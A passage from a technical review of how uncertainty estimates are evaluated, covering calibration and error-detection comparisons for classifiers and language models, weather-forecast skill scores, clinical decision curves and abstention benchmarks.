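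More recent comparisons don't always follow the advice about temperature scaling. In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) compared ten uncertainty methods with their own simplified classifier, a single network that needs no sampling. Its ECE was 0.010, while the others ranged from 0.044 to 0.102. But their method ends with temperature scaling, which they list among the competitors as a separate method. Their classifier also labelled at most 86.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, well below the 93.6% of a network in van Amersfoort and colleagues' experiments. Mean replacement would also give a very low ECE, so the lead in ECE is weak evidence. The classifier's AUROC of 0.802 for detecting unfamiliar images is more informative.

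### Five tasks on seven datasets

Error detection is hard to compare across models. Ashukha and colleagues point out that each model makes different mistakes, so the AUROC for detecting them measures performance on a different task each time. A model that makes a few subtle errors can get a lower AUROC than one that makes many obvious ones.

Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation*, avoided this problem by comparing several uncertainty scores for the same model. They tested each score on five tasks, using seven tables of records with yes-or-no outcomes on subjects including income, credit cards and heart disease. The first task was to send the most uncertain cases to an expert who always answers correctly. The other four were to detect errors, detect individual unfamiliar cases, detect a change in a whole batch of cases, and predict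 how much accuracy would fall after a change.

For the tasks that concern errors, the simple baseline was the probability the model gave to the label it chose. For the two detection tasks that concern unfamiliar data, it was the average distance to the ten nearest training cases with the same label. The table gives the averages for a deep ensemble of ten networks. Higher scores are better except in the last column.

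| Score | Deferring to an expert | Detecting errors | Detecting unfamiliar cases | Detecting a changed batch | Error in predicted accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 0.955 | 0.798 | 0.639 | 0.956 | 0.056 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.955 | 0.798 | 0.506 | 0.899 | 0.056 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.955 | 0.796 | 0.470 | 0.893 | 0.092 |
| Epistemic part | 0.947 | 0.748 | 0.579 | 0.932 | 0.092 |
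| Conformal p-value | 0.947 | 0.725 | 0.506 | 0.749 | 0.056 |

No advanced score beat the baseline on any task. Some ties were inevitable because, when there are only two possible outcomes, total uncertainty rises as the model's probability for its chosen label falls, so the two scores rank cases identically. Splitting uncertainty into its two parts did not help either. A plain distance was a better guide to unfamiliar cases than the epistemic part, which should in theory be the best. With CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, the epistemic part also detected errors less well than the baseline, with an AUROC of 0.676 compared with 0.806.

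The baseline in this comparison uses the ensemble's own averaged probability, so the result is not evidence against the ensemble itself. Bouvier and colleagues also left most of the models at their software's default settings, and careful tuning might have improved the advanced scores' results. The changes in the data were mild. In the income data, for instance, the models were trained on men and the unfamiliar cases were women, with the column for sex removed. The baseline had the best result, at 0.639, but would still miss many such cases.

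### Neural networks against an exact Gaussian process

*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) compared three neural methods with a Gaussian process. Simulations of air or water flow cannot represent every small eddy, so they approximate their effect with a formula called a turbulence closure. Some engineers replace this formula with a neural network and need to know when the network is working outside the range of its training data.

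The team generated data from a published closure with two inputs and three outputs. Inside the training range, the exact Gaussian process had a typical error of 0.00002, against 0.00046 for an ensemble of 40 small networks. Outside the range, the Gaussian process was still the most accurate, but by a small margin, and the ensemble had the best log-likelihood in both tests. A smooth formula with two inputs and no noise is close to ideal for a Gaussian process, so the result outside the range counts in the ensemble's favour.

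The ensemble also needs less computation than an exact Gaussian process, which would have to work with a matrix of 6.4 billion entries for the 80,000 training points. Grogan and colleagues conclude that ensembles may be the most practical choice for large problems. Their data came from a known formula, though, and measurements of real turbulence would be noisier.

### Token probabilities and answer length

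A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives each token a probability. Liang and colleagues call these probabilities the simplest and most common baseline for language models. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer:

p(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L,

where L is the number of tokens. This product shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 95%, an answer of five tokens gets 77% and an answer of 20 tokens gets 36%, even if the longer one only uses more words to make the same point. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over the tokens.

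Gillis and Trappenberg also note that the same answer can be phrased in many ways, so a low probability may mean only that the model had other ways to phrase it. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, which addresses this problem. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same and calculates the entropy across the groups. If eight of ten answers name Paris in various ways and two name Lyon, the entropy is 0.50.

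Newer methods often improve only a little on plain probabilities. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tokens with similar meanings and adds up their probabilities. For six small models, this method scored 0.03 to 0.06 higher than plain probability on questions from Google searches and 0.01 to 0.02 higher on another dataset. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) proposes a method that uses only the highest probabilities among sampled answers. It also mentions studies that found the likelihood of a single answer simple and effective.

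The way evaluators decide which answers are correct can also bias the comparison. Many studies use ROUGE, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. A correct but wordy answer can get a low ROUGE score and so be marked wrong. If an uncertainty method also gives wordy answers high uncertainty, it will seem to detect errors even though it is only responding to length.

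Suppose half of all answers are correct, half are long, and length is unrelated to correctness. Length then has an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting wrong answers. If the evaluator marks half of the long correct answers as wrong, the measured AUROC rises to 0.63.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that errors of this kind systematically distort AUROC, whereas random marking errors only pull it towards 0.5 without favouring any method. They tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four sets of questions, and found that the ranking of the methods changed across seven ways of marking answers. Answer length alone competed well when word overlap decided which answers were correct, but came last when another language model marked them. Language-model judges agreed best with human marks on 450 of the answers.

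*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a similar effect from changing how answers are graded. With Mistral 7B answering Google questions, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.852 under ROUGE but 0.584 under a language-model judge. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure, but the drop is 31% relative to the original score. Repeating the sentences in an answer, which added no information, also raised the AUROC under ROUGE to as high as 0.964.

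This study found length more useful than Santilli and colleagues did. The table gives the average AUROC on three question sets, where a language model marked the answers. EigenScore measures how much the model's internal states vary between answers.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
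| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length across answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

The length of a single answer was the worst of the scores tested on Llama, as in Santilli and colleagues' experiments, but on Mistral it beat perplexity and nearly matched EigenScore. Wrong answers in this study tended to be longer, perhaps because a model that starts with a mistake keeps elaborating on it. Length can therefore help identify errors, though how much it helps depends on the model. Measuring length takes almost no computation, so a method that cannot beat it is hard to justify.

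### The clustering critique

*Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) makes the more fundamental argument that the main uncertainty methods for language models are only unsupervised clustering, which sorts outputs into groups without any information about which are right. The methods measure whether a model's answers agree with each other. If a model gives the same false answer ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is zero, and no way of grouping the answers will reveal the mistake.

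Semantic entropy explicitly groups answers by meaning. Other methods estimate the number of different meanings from the similarity between every pair of answers. One of them, EigV, gives 1 if five answers all agree and 5 if they have nothing in common. A third approach, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability the model assigns to "True".

Chen and colleagues' case is weakest for their claim that P(True) measures only self-agreement. Their evidence is a plot of a model's internal states in which answers with high and low P(True) form separate groups. A method that recognised correct answers perfectly would also produce two groups, so the plot does not show that the claim is true.

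They also show that the methods differ in which answers they flag as uncertain. For one model (Qwen2.5-32B) and one set of questions, they took the answers that each method rated most uncertain. They measured the overlap between two methods as the number of answers both flagged divided by the number either flagged. The last row of the table gives the approximate overlap between two methods that flag answers at random.

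| Methods compared | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and EigV | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
| EigV and P(True) | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |
| Random flags | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.176 |

An overlap of 0.080 means that P(True) also flagged 15% of the answers that semantic entropy flagged, compared with 10% expected by chance. Someone who checked only flagged answers would therefore check mostly different ones depending on the method. Low overlap does not prove that both methods are bad, since they might catch different kinds of error, but methods that caught most of the same errors would overlap much more.

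Chen and colleagues reply to several objections. A Bayesian might argue that an uncertainty estimate should reflect the model's beliefs. If bad training data have led to a false belief, high confidence reflects that belief accurately, and the fault lies with the model rather than the estimate. Chen and colleagues accept this distinction but answer that such an estimate is useless as a safeguard. They add that researchers already judge these methods by how well they predict whether an answer is correct.

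Another objection is that self-agreement predicts correctness well enough. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent support for this objection. It compared 21 methods on five language models, using trivia, mathematics and programming questions and seven measures of performance. EigV and Deg, a related method that also compares sampled answers, performed best overall, though results varied with the task and with whether the model wrote out its reasoning. Self-agreement clearly does carry information about correctness, so "just clustering" is too dismissive a description.

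Chen and colleagues reply that a high AUROC comes mostly from errors that are easy to detect, so the average hides the dangerous cases. They propose setting a very low false alarm rate, such as one alarm per 1,000 correct answers, and counting the errors caught at that rate.

Detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of errors when few false alarms are allowed. In an invented example, one detector identifies 70% of errors perfectly but cannot distinguish the other 30%, the confident ones, from correct answers. A second detector's scores form two overlapping bell curves, with errors scoring somewhat higher than correct answers on average. Both have an AUROC of 0.85, but with one false alarm per 1,000 correct answers, the first catches 70% of errors and the second catches 5%.

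But a very low false alarm rate does not suit every use. If missed errors do far more harm than false alarms, a user might accept false alarms on half of the correct answers. At that rate, the second detector catches 93% of errors, compared with 85% for the first. Chen and colleagues borrowed their measure from research on privacy attacks, where an attacker who identifies even a few people with certainty does serious damage. A hospital should base its false alarm rate on how much harm missed errors and false alarms would do there, as with the treatment threshold in the earlier examples. Very low rates also require a lot of data, because 1,000 correct answers allow only one false alarm.

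They also propose building conformal sets of answers from each uncertainty score and comparing their sizes at equal coverage, where smaller sets indicate a better score. If a score gives false answers high confidence, its sets need many alternatives to reach the required coverage. This test can miss such overconfidence if the coverage target is too low. For example, if a model is confidently wrong on 15% of questions, sets with 80% coverage can omit the correct answer for all of those questions and stay small, but sets with 90% coverage must include it for at least a third of them.

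Some engineers object that a method's many settings are useful because they can adjust them to the risks of a task. Chen and colleagues agree that users should choose their own threshold, but they do not think the score itself should change with the sampling settings. For example, if a model always picks its most likely token, all its answers to a question are identical, so their agreement is useless as a measure of uncertainty. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across the whole range of settings.

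Individual claims in open-ended writing, such as the dose in a treatment plan, can be true or false even if the writing has no single correct answer, as critics also object. Chen and colleagues argue that larger models may not solve the problem because training on human preferences encourages an authoritative tone, which can make errors more persuasive. Ou and colleagues found that larger models get lower uncertainty estimates, but a lower estimate is an improvement only if the model makes correspondingly fewer errors.

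### Where complex methods win

Chen and colleagues exempt methods that learn from answers already marked right or wrong, and these methods have some of the clearest wins over simple scores. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, tested 27 methods on models that look at a screenshot, read an instruction and choose where to click. A wrong click has consequences, so a warning beforehand would be useful. They paired four open-weight models with four sets of screenshots, for 16 combinations.

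Methods that use a model's internal states had the highest AUROC for detecting wrong clicks in 13 of the 16 combinations. On average, the best of them beat the best method based on token probabilities by 0.076. The lead was 0.028 for one small general-purpose model and 0.11 for a model built specifically for clicking. SAPLMA, a small classifier trained on the internal states that accompany right and wrong answers, had the highest AUROC in seven combinations.

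The advantage depends on what the user needs. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the method that best detected wrong clicks was not the best at ranking them by how far they missed. Some methods based on internal states were also badly calibrated when the model was often wrong, with an ECE above 0.40 even after recalibration.

Companies that sell access to their models usually keep internal states private, so Kumar and colleagues could use only eight methods on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of those methods on an open model barely predicted their ranking on these three, with an average correlation of 0.08. Asking the model how confident it was worked best in half of the tests, but its AUROC ranged from 0.966 in one test to 0.478, worse than chance, in another. A developer who chose a method from published results on a different model could easily choose a useless one.

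The benchmark also includes a version of the conformal test. Kumar and colleagues drew a circle around each predicted click, large enough to contain the centre of the target 90% of the time. The no-information reference uses the same radius for every click. Adjusting the radius to the estimated uncertainty reduced it from 743 to 481 pixels in one case and from 1,124 to 900 in another. These are real gains, but the smaller circles still cover much of a typical screen and would not help anyone decide whether a click on a small button is safe.

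*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a second result in favour of internal states, this time for recognising statements that a model has made up. It compared a detector that reads the model's internal states with a separate language model acting as judge. To check whether output length explained the difference, it divided the outputs into four equal groups by length. The detector had the higher AUROC in every group, by 0.012 to 0.072. It also scored higher on the longest tenth of outputs, but there were only 31 of these, so the difference could be due to chance.

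### Weak baselines and fair ones

A win over a weak baseline shows very little, and several of the comparisons above used weak baselines. The simplest fault is unequal tuning. A network can lose to a Bayesian method because it lacks temperature scaling, which adjusts a single constant, and an undertrained ensemble can make 70 copies of one network look like 100. Someone who spends a week adjusting a new method should spend similar effort on the old one, using the same held-out data. This also applies when the simple method wins, so Bouvier and colleagues' results would be more convincing if they had tuned the advanced methods.

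Giving both methods equal computation is harder. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy required ten sampled answers per question, while perplexity needed only one. Semantic entropy did slightly worse than perplexity on Llama, but its AUROC was almost 0.1 higher on Mistral. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) estimates confidence by counting the tokens at which two models strongly disagree about what comes next. This gave better calibration than probability-based and stated confidence on six sets of mathematics problems. But it requires a second model, so a fair baseline would use one too, for instance by averaging the two models' probabilities. Ashukha and colleagues' random crops are a baseline with equal computation, because they use one run of the network for each version of the image.

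Access to labels can matter even more. SAPLMA learns from labelled answers, whereas perplexity uses none. Recalibrating perplexity with the same labels would not close the gap in AUROC, because recalibration normally leaves the order of the answers unchanged. A fairer baseline would be a small classifier trained on the same labelled answers, using only token probabilities and answer length. If SAPLMA beat that classifier, the advantage would have to come from the internal states.

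Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models to mark answers, but advise comparing their marks with those of human markers before each new use. They also warn against using the same model to mark answers and to estimate uncertainty, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as the model will mark confident errors as correct.

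## Studies of the decisions made with uncertainty estimates

Weather forecasters have a standard way of comparing a forecast with a simple baseline, called a skill score. The usual baseline is climatology, the long-run frequency of each kind of weather at a given place and time of year. If S is a score that is zero for a perfect forecast and higher for worse ones,

skill = 1 − S(forecast) / S(climatology).

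A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast as good as climatology has a skill of 0, and a worse one has negative skill.

### Forecasts three and four weeks ahead

Climatology is hard to beat a few weeks ahead, because today's weather is little guide to the weather that far out. Since August 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run the AI Weather Quest, a real-time competition to forecast temperature, air pressure and rainfall three and four weeks ahead.

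ECMWF's *Evaluation System* explains the scoring. The organisers use 20 years of records to divide the weather at each place into five equally common ranges, such as the coldest fifth, the next coldest and so on. Climatology gives each range a probability of 20%. The ranked probability score is

RPS = Σₖ (Yₖ − Oₖ)²,

where Yₖ is the forecast probability that the outcome is in range k or a lower one, and Oₖ is 1 if it was and 0 if it was not. A near miss gets a smaller penalty than a forecast at the wrong end of the scale.

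Even a good forecast has little skill by this measure. Suppose the true chance of the coldest fifth has risen to 30%, the true chance of the warmest has fallen to 10%, and a team forecasts exactly these probabilities. The forecast's expected score is 0.76, compared with 0.80 for climatology, so its skill is only 0.05.

In the competition period from December 2025 to February 2026, 7 of the 18 eligible teams beat climatology, according to ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026). The table shows the skill of one of the top three teams, from the Jiangsu Climate Center in China, and of ECMWF's physics-based model. The team blends that model's raw forecasts with corrected ones.

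| | Team, week 3 | Team, week 4 | ECMWF model, week 3 | ECMWF model, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.057 | 0.062 | 0.036 |
| Air pressure | 0.047 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 0.020 |
| Rainfall | 0.065 | 0.046 | 0.013 | −0.005 |

A ranking would show only that this team did well. The skill scores also show that the team's pressure forecasts for week 4 were practically worthless, and that the physics-based model's rainfall forecasts for that week were slightly worse than climatology.

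A fixed baseline also lets researchers track progress. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Weather Quest*, counted five models that beat climatology at both lead times in autumn 2025 and seven that winter, and suggested that teams were improving their systems. But ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) found that much of the increase in skilful models came from new entrants. Among models that had taken part in most weeks, the number with positive skill stayed fairly stable.

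### Choosing what to compare with

A skill score can rise because the baseline got worse. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested AI forecasts of when the monsoon rains would begin in different parts of India. When they added the years 1965–1978 to a test on 2019–2024, the average error of the climatology baseline grew by about a day. The models then appeared more skilful, mainly because the rains had started at more unusual times in the earlier period.

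For forecasts a few days ahead, climatology is too easy to beat, so researchers usually compare AI models with a physics-based ensemble, a set of simulations from slightly different starting conditions. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), the AI models WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen improved the continuous ranked probability score by 25% and 17% over ECMWF's ensemble at three days. But statistically correcting the same ensemble improved its score by 14%. Against the corrected ensemble, which is a fairer baseline, the AI models' improvements shrink to about 13% and 3%.

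An average score can also hide how a model performs in dangerous weather. *Beyond the record* (2026) compared four AI models' two-day forecasts with those of the physics-based ensemble. On overall wind speed, two of the AI models scored 19.5% and 18.6% worse than the ensemble. On a version of the score that focuses on record-breaking winds, the same two models scored 18.9% and 16.1% better. Someone choosing a storm-warning system by the overall score would have rejected both models.

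### Skill scores for the clinic

Adding a baseline does not fix a score that is wrong for the decision. In the clinic from the earlier examples, always stating the disease rate of 8% is equivalent to climatology and has a Brier score of 0.0736. Both models beat this baseline, with a Brier skill of 4.2% for Model A and 3.3% for Model B. Model A looks better, but at the clinic's threshold of 10% it leads to the same decisions as treating nobody.

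A skill score cannot change the order of the models, because it divides every model's score by the same number. To be useful here, the baseline has to be a policy, and the comparison has to use the costs of the decisions.

Weather forecasters have a measure of this kind, called relative economic value. It assumes that a user can pay a cost C to protect against an event, and suffers a loss L if the event comes without protection. The user should protect whenever the probability is above C/L. If E is the average expense,

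value = (E_climatology − E_forecast) / (E_climatology − E_perfect).

Someone who knows only the climatology would either always protect or never protect, whichever costs less, and that choice has a value of 0. In the clinic, treating nobody costs 0.72 per patient and perfect foresight would cost nothing. Model A therefore has a value of 0, and Model B has a value of 0.25/0.72, or 0.35.

The value of a forecast depends on the user's ratio of cost to loss. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared a single AI forecast with an ensemble for predicting unusually warm weather a day ahead. The single forecast helped users with ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble helped those between 0.01 and 0.71. A user with a ratio of 0.03, who loses about 33 times as much from a missed event as protection costs, would therefore benefit from the ensemble but not from the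 single forecast. A forecast's value is highest for users whose ratio equals the event's long-run frequency, because for them always protecting and never protecting cost the same.

One common way of calculating this value hides miscalibration. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which forecasts heavy rain, tries every available probability threshold for each user and reports the best result. By that method Model A would also get 0.35, since any threshold between 1% and 9% separates its two groups of patients. But the clinic would gain this only if someone told it to treat patients at a stated risk of, say, 5%, and would gain nothing if it assumed the stated risks were accurate.

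### Decision curve analysis

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a similar comparison to medicine in 2006. Decision curve analysis compares a model with treating all patients and treating none, across a range of thresholds. Its measure is the net benefit:

NB(t) = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where t is the threshold, n the number of patients, TP the number of ill patients treated and FP the number of healthy ones treated. The factor t/(1 − t) expresses the harm of a needless treatment as a fraction of the benefit of treating someone who is ill. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine needless treatments cancel out one useful one.

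Treating nobody always has a net benefit of 0. With model B, the clinic treats half its patients, and 15% of those treated are ill, so the net benefit is 0.075 − 0.425/9, or 0.028. This is as good as treating 28 ill patients in every 1,000 and no healthy ones. The table also shows results for a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Treat all | Treat none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
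| 5% | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.028 | −0.022 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | −0.150 | 0 |

At 5%, Model A is useful, but Model B is no better than treating everyone. At 20%, neither model is useful because neither leads the clinic to treat anyone. A doctor can see this from the curves without knowing about scoring rules.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, reduces the comparison to two checks. A model is better than treating nobody if the disease rate among the patients it selects is above the threshold. It is better than treating everybody if the rate among the patients it leaves out is below the threshold. The first check follows from rewriting the formula as

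NB(t) = s × (r − t) / (1 − t),

where s is the share of patients selected and r is their disease rate. For Model B at 10%, that is 0.5 × 0.05/0.9, which is again 0.028.

The checks also show how a model can do harm. Suppose that two equal groups have risks of 7% and 1%, and that a model doubles both. It still ranks the patients correctly, so the doubling would not lower its ranking score. But a clinic that treats patients above a 10% threshold would treat everyone in the first group, because the model estimates their risk at 14%. Their actual disease rate is 7%, so the net benefit is −0.017, and the clinic would do better without the model. If a model understates the risks, the clinic may leave out patients it should treat, and the result can be worse than treating everybody.

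Calibration provably prevents both kinds of harm on average, but Hoessly adds that it is not necessary to prevent them. Model B, for example, is miscalibrated but still passes both checks at the clinic's threshold.

### Medical models that add little

Recent medical studies that include decision curves often find only small gains. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) compared methods for predicting an event, such as death from a disease, when another event may happen first. On data from SEER, a US cancer registry, all the methods had similar curves and beat both default policies up to a threshold of about 50%. On data from the Framingham heart study, a random forest and a neural network did best, but their net benefit was at most about 0.020, or 20 patients per 1,000. On two other datasets, the predictions were of limited use for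 decisions.

The SEER result suggests that which method is used matters much less than whether one is used at all. A table ranking the methods by scores with three decimal places would give the opposite impression.

*Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) describes a model that detects a heart valve with two flaps instead of the usual three. Using the model was better than treating nobody at every threshold examined, but it was better than treating everybody only at thresholds above about 23%. If the next step were a harmless confirmatory scan, a hospital might reasonably set its threshold at 10%, in which case it should scan everyone rather than use the model.

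That conclusion depends on how common the condition is. It was fairly common in this group, which made treating everybody attractive. In a general population, far fewer people have it, so scanning everyone would mostly waste time, and the model might be worth using at 10%. A decision curve from one hospital therefore doesn't show whether the model is worth using at another, even if it is equally accurate at both.

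These results are also calculations from existing records. A negative net benefit means that a clinic would have done worse by following the model, not that researchers observed harm to patients.

### Which measures to report

Few people in this debate want to drop the usual scores altogether. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) recommends using decision curves alongside traditional performance measures. Developers often don't know which threshold a hospital will use, and a calibration plot can show them what to fix. Schneider and colleagues would also keep log loss and ECE, but not as the main evidence that a method is good. Hoessly notes that recent reporting guidelines for clinical prediction models, including TRIPOD+AI, recommend or at least mention net benefit.

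Researchers agree less on how to draw the curves. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares decision curves with two alternatives that plot a loss against the relative cost of the two errors. A Brier curve uses the model's probabilities as they are. A cost curve uses the best threshold for each cost, as *MW-Nowcast* does. The gap between the two is the loss from miscalibration. For Model A at the clinic's costs, the Brier curve corresponds to a loss of 0.72 per patient and the cost curve to 0.47, so plotting both would show that Model A contains useful information and that the clinic needs to recalibrate it. A decision curve alone would show only a net benefit of zero.

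Another drawback of decision curves is that the same net benefit represents different amounts of harm at different thresholds. A net benefit of 0.02 always means 20 ill patients per 1,000, but missing an ill patient is as bad as treating a healthy one at a threshold of 50%, and 99 times as bad at 1%. Averaging the heights of the curve across thresholds would therefore make little sense.

No single measure seems to be enough for continuous monitoring. QUMPHY's *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026), from a European measurement project, compared eight uncertainty methods for detecting an irregular heartbeat and estimating blood pressure from wearable pulse sensor signals. The best method depended on the task, the measure and whether the researchers looked at all patients together or at small groups. They argue for checking small groups, because a doctor may have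 only one or a few measurements from a patient and gains little from good calibration over thousands of others.

### Rankings by score and by payoff

Choosing a model by its score would do little harm if that model usually also led to the best decisions. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, tested whether it does by comparing ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with an AI model, ArchesWeatherGen, on decisions about frost, heat and wind power.

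In the frost task, a farmer chooses whether to protect plants that die below a critical temperature and are safe 3°C above it. The researchers varied the critical temperature from −4°C to 4°C, along with the relative cost of protecting needlessly and failing to protect. Forecast scores did not reliably predict which of the two models would lead to better decisions, and the better model could change even between similar tasks. Because the study compared only two models, it does not show how often relying on a score would lead someone choosing among many models to pick a worse one.

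Raeth and Ludwig also measured decision calibration, which is how closely the cost a forecast predicts matches the actual cost. They want the actual cost to be low as well. This is sensible because, in the clinic, the constant forecast passes the calibration check and Model B fails it.

In a broader test, Schneider and colleagues trained ten models, from logistic regression to a deep ensemble, on each of five datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, and did the same for numerical outcomes. They ranked the models by each score and by the payoff from decisions, and repeated this 100 times with different splits of the data.

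They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.8 means that the rankings agree on 90% of pairs, not 80% as the paper states.

The table shows the lowest and highest median τ across the five datasets. The last column is for the prior-weighted score that the researchers designed for that kind of decision. This score averages the payoff over a range of plausible costs.

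| Decision | Log loss | ECE | Matching prior-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat or not | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.61 | 0.58 to 0.80 |
| Answer or abstain | −0.48 to 0.81 | −0.08 to 0.44 | 0.33 to 0.92 |
| Select the top k, yes-or-no outcomes | −0.24 to 0.55 | −0.29 to 0.43 | −0.11 to 1.00 |
| Select the top k, numerical outcomes | −0.18 to 0.72 | −0.53 to 0.34 | 0.81 to 0.96 |

For decisions like the clinic's, log loss was a fairly good guide. On heart disease data, its median τ was 0.50, compared with 0.58 for the matching score, so the two would have ordered about 75% and 79% of pairs correctly. The matching score's modest advantage suggests that the case of Models A and B is possible but not typical.

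Log loss was much less dependable for abstention. On wine-quality data its τ was −0.48, so a lower log loss usually went with a worse payoff. The theory gives a reason to expect poor results here, since log loss puts most of its weight on very small penalties for abstaining.

The matching score had an advantage in these tests because the researchers drew the decision costs from the same distribution they had used to design it. To check this, they kept the score, which they had designed for a typical treatment threshold of about 10%, and changed the decisions so that the typical threshold was 20%, then 50%, then 90%. The score did somewhat worse but stayed among the best. Classification accuracy, which measures performance only at a 50% threshold, did much better when that was the typical threshold.

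Even with this advantage, the matching score did not come first on two of the five datasets when the task was to select the top items and outcomes were yes-or-no. Schneider and colleagues suggest that picking the top 1% was too easy on many of the datasets, because every model could find a few obvious cases. When models perform almost equally well, their order is largely due to chance, so no score can reliably predict it.

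### Wind power and loans

Three case studies used payoffs that the researchers had not designed their scores to match. In the first, a Belgian wind farm sells electricity a day ahead. If it then produces more or less than it sold, it settles the difference at a second price, known as the balancing price. Its payoff for each hour is

day-ahead price × amount sold + balancing price × (amount produced − amount sold).

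The farm can abstain when the forecast is too uncertain. Schneider and colleagues trained ten models on data from June to November 2024 and calculated what the farm would have earned with each one in December. They then resampled the days of December 100 times to see how much the results varied.

| Score | Median τ with payoff | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
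| ECE | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| Prior-weighted, abstention | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Prior-weighted, selection | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

Both ranges include zero, so the researchers overstate the result when they describe their scores as the only ones with a stable positive relationship to the payoff. A τ of 0.16 means that a score orders about 58% of pairs correctly, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. The result does count against log loss and ECE, which showed no sign of being useful here. But it comes from one wind farm in one month, and the payoff also depended on electricity prices, which an estimate of wind power cannot predict.

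Using most of the ten models, the farm sold at a loss at 11 pm on 3 December. The uncertainty estimate from linear regression, the simplest model, was high enough for the farm to abstain. One hour is not enough to judge the method, but the result is a reason to include simple models in such comparisons.

In the second case study, a bank approves or refuses credit. If a borrower defaults, the bank loses 75% of the credit line, and if it turns away a good borrower, it loses the profit it would have made. The best approval threshold therefore differs between customers. Averaged over two datasets, the prior-weighted score for yes-or-no decisions agreed best with the bank's payoff, even though the actual thresholds in one dataset were quite unlike those assumed in the score. This is better evidence for the approach than the wind farm case provides.

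In the third, an investor with a fixed budget lends to the applicants who seem most likely to repay. The score designed for selecting the top items was only the second best at matching the investor's returns. Returns depend on the size and interest of each loan as well as on repayment, but the score counts every good loan equally.

### Abstention and the option of never answering

The simplest policy for a system that may decline to answer is never to answer. This policy makes no mistakes but helps no one, so a system that does worse than this should not be used.

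Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, propose a score with this policy built in. They start from a cost of 1 for a wrong answer and γ for declining, and average over possible values of γ. The user chooses a setting n that controls how heavily the score penalises confident mistakes. For the strictest setting, and a question with very many possible answers, the cost of one response is

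u if the answer is right, and u − ln u if it is wrong,

where u is the stated probability of error. A system that always states u = 1 has every answer rejected and scores exactly 1.

Suppose a system answers 60% of questions correctly and always reports 99% confidence. Its average cost is 0.01 + 0.4 × 4.61, or 1.85, which is worse than never answering. If it reported 60% confidence, its cost would be 0.77. The area under the risk–coverage curve, a popular measure for such systems, would be the same in both cases because it depends only on how the system ranks its answers. Estienne and colleagues consider this a major flaw in the measure, since a user who sets a threshold needs meaningful confidence values.

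In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested language models' abstention on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one version of the test, they removed the correct option and added "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so that abstaining was always right. The five models differed considerably in how often they abstained, and some kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence.

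In this version, a program that always abstains would get full marks without reading the questions, though it would get none on the original questions. A high rate of abstention therefore means little unless the model also answers well when it can. The added option, "insufficient information", is also poorly worded, because a model might have all the information it needs to rule out every remaining diagnosis.

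The team also added warnings that some clinical details might be missing, without removing any. The models' accuracy hardly changed. Giving the same answers was reasonable, since the questions still contained all the original details. GPT-5 answered 82% to 84% of questions correctly and was the only model with fairly good calibration. It stated slightly less confidence than its accuracy justified.

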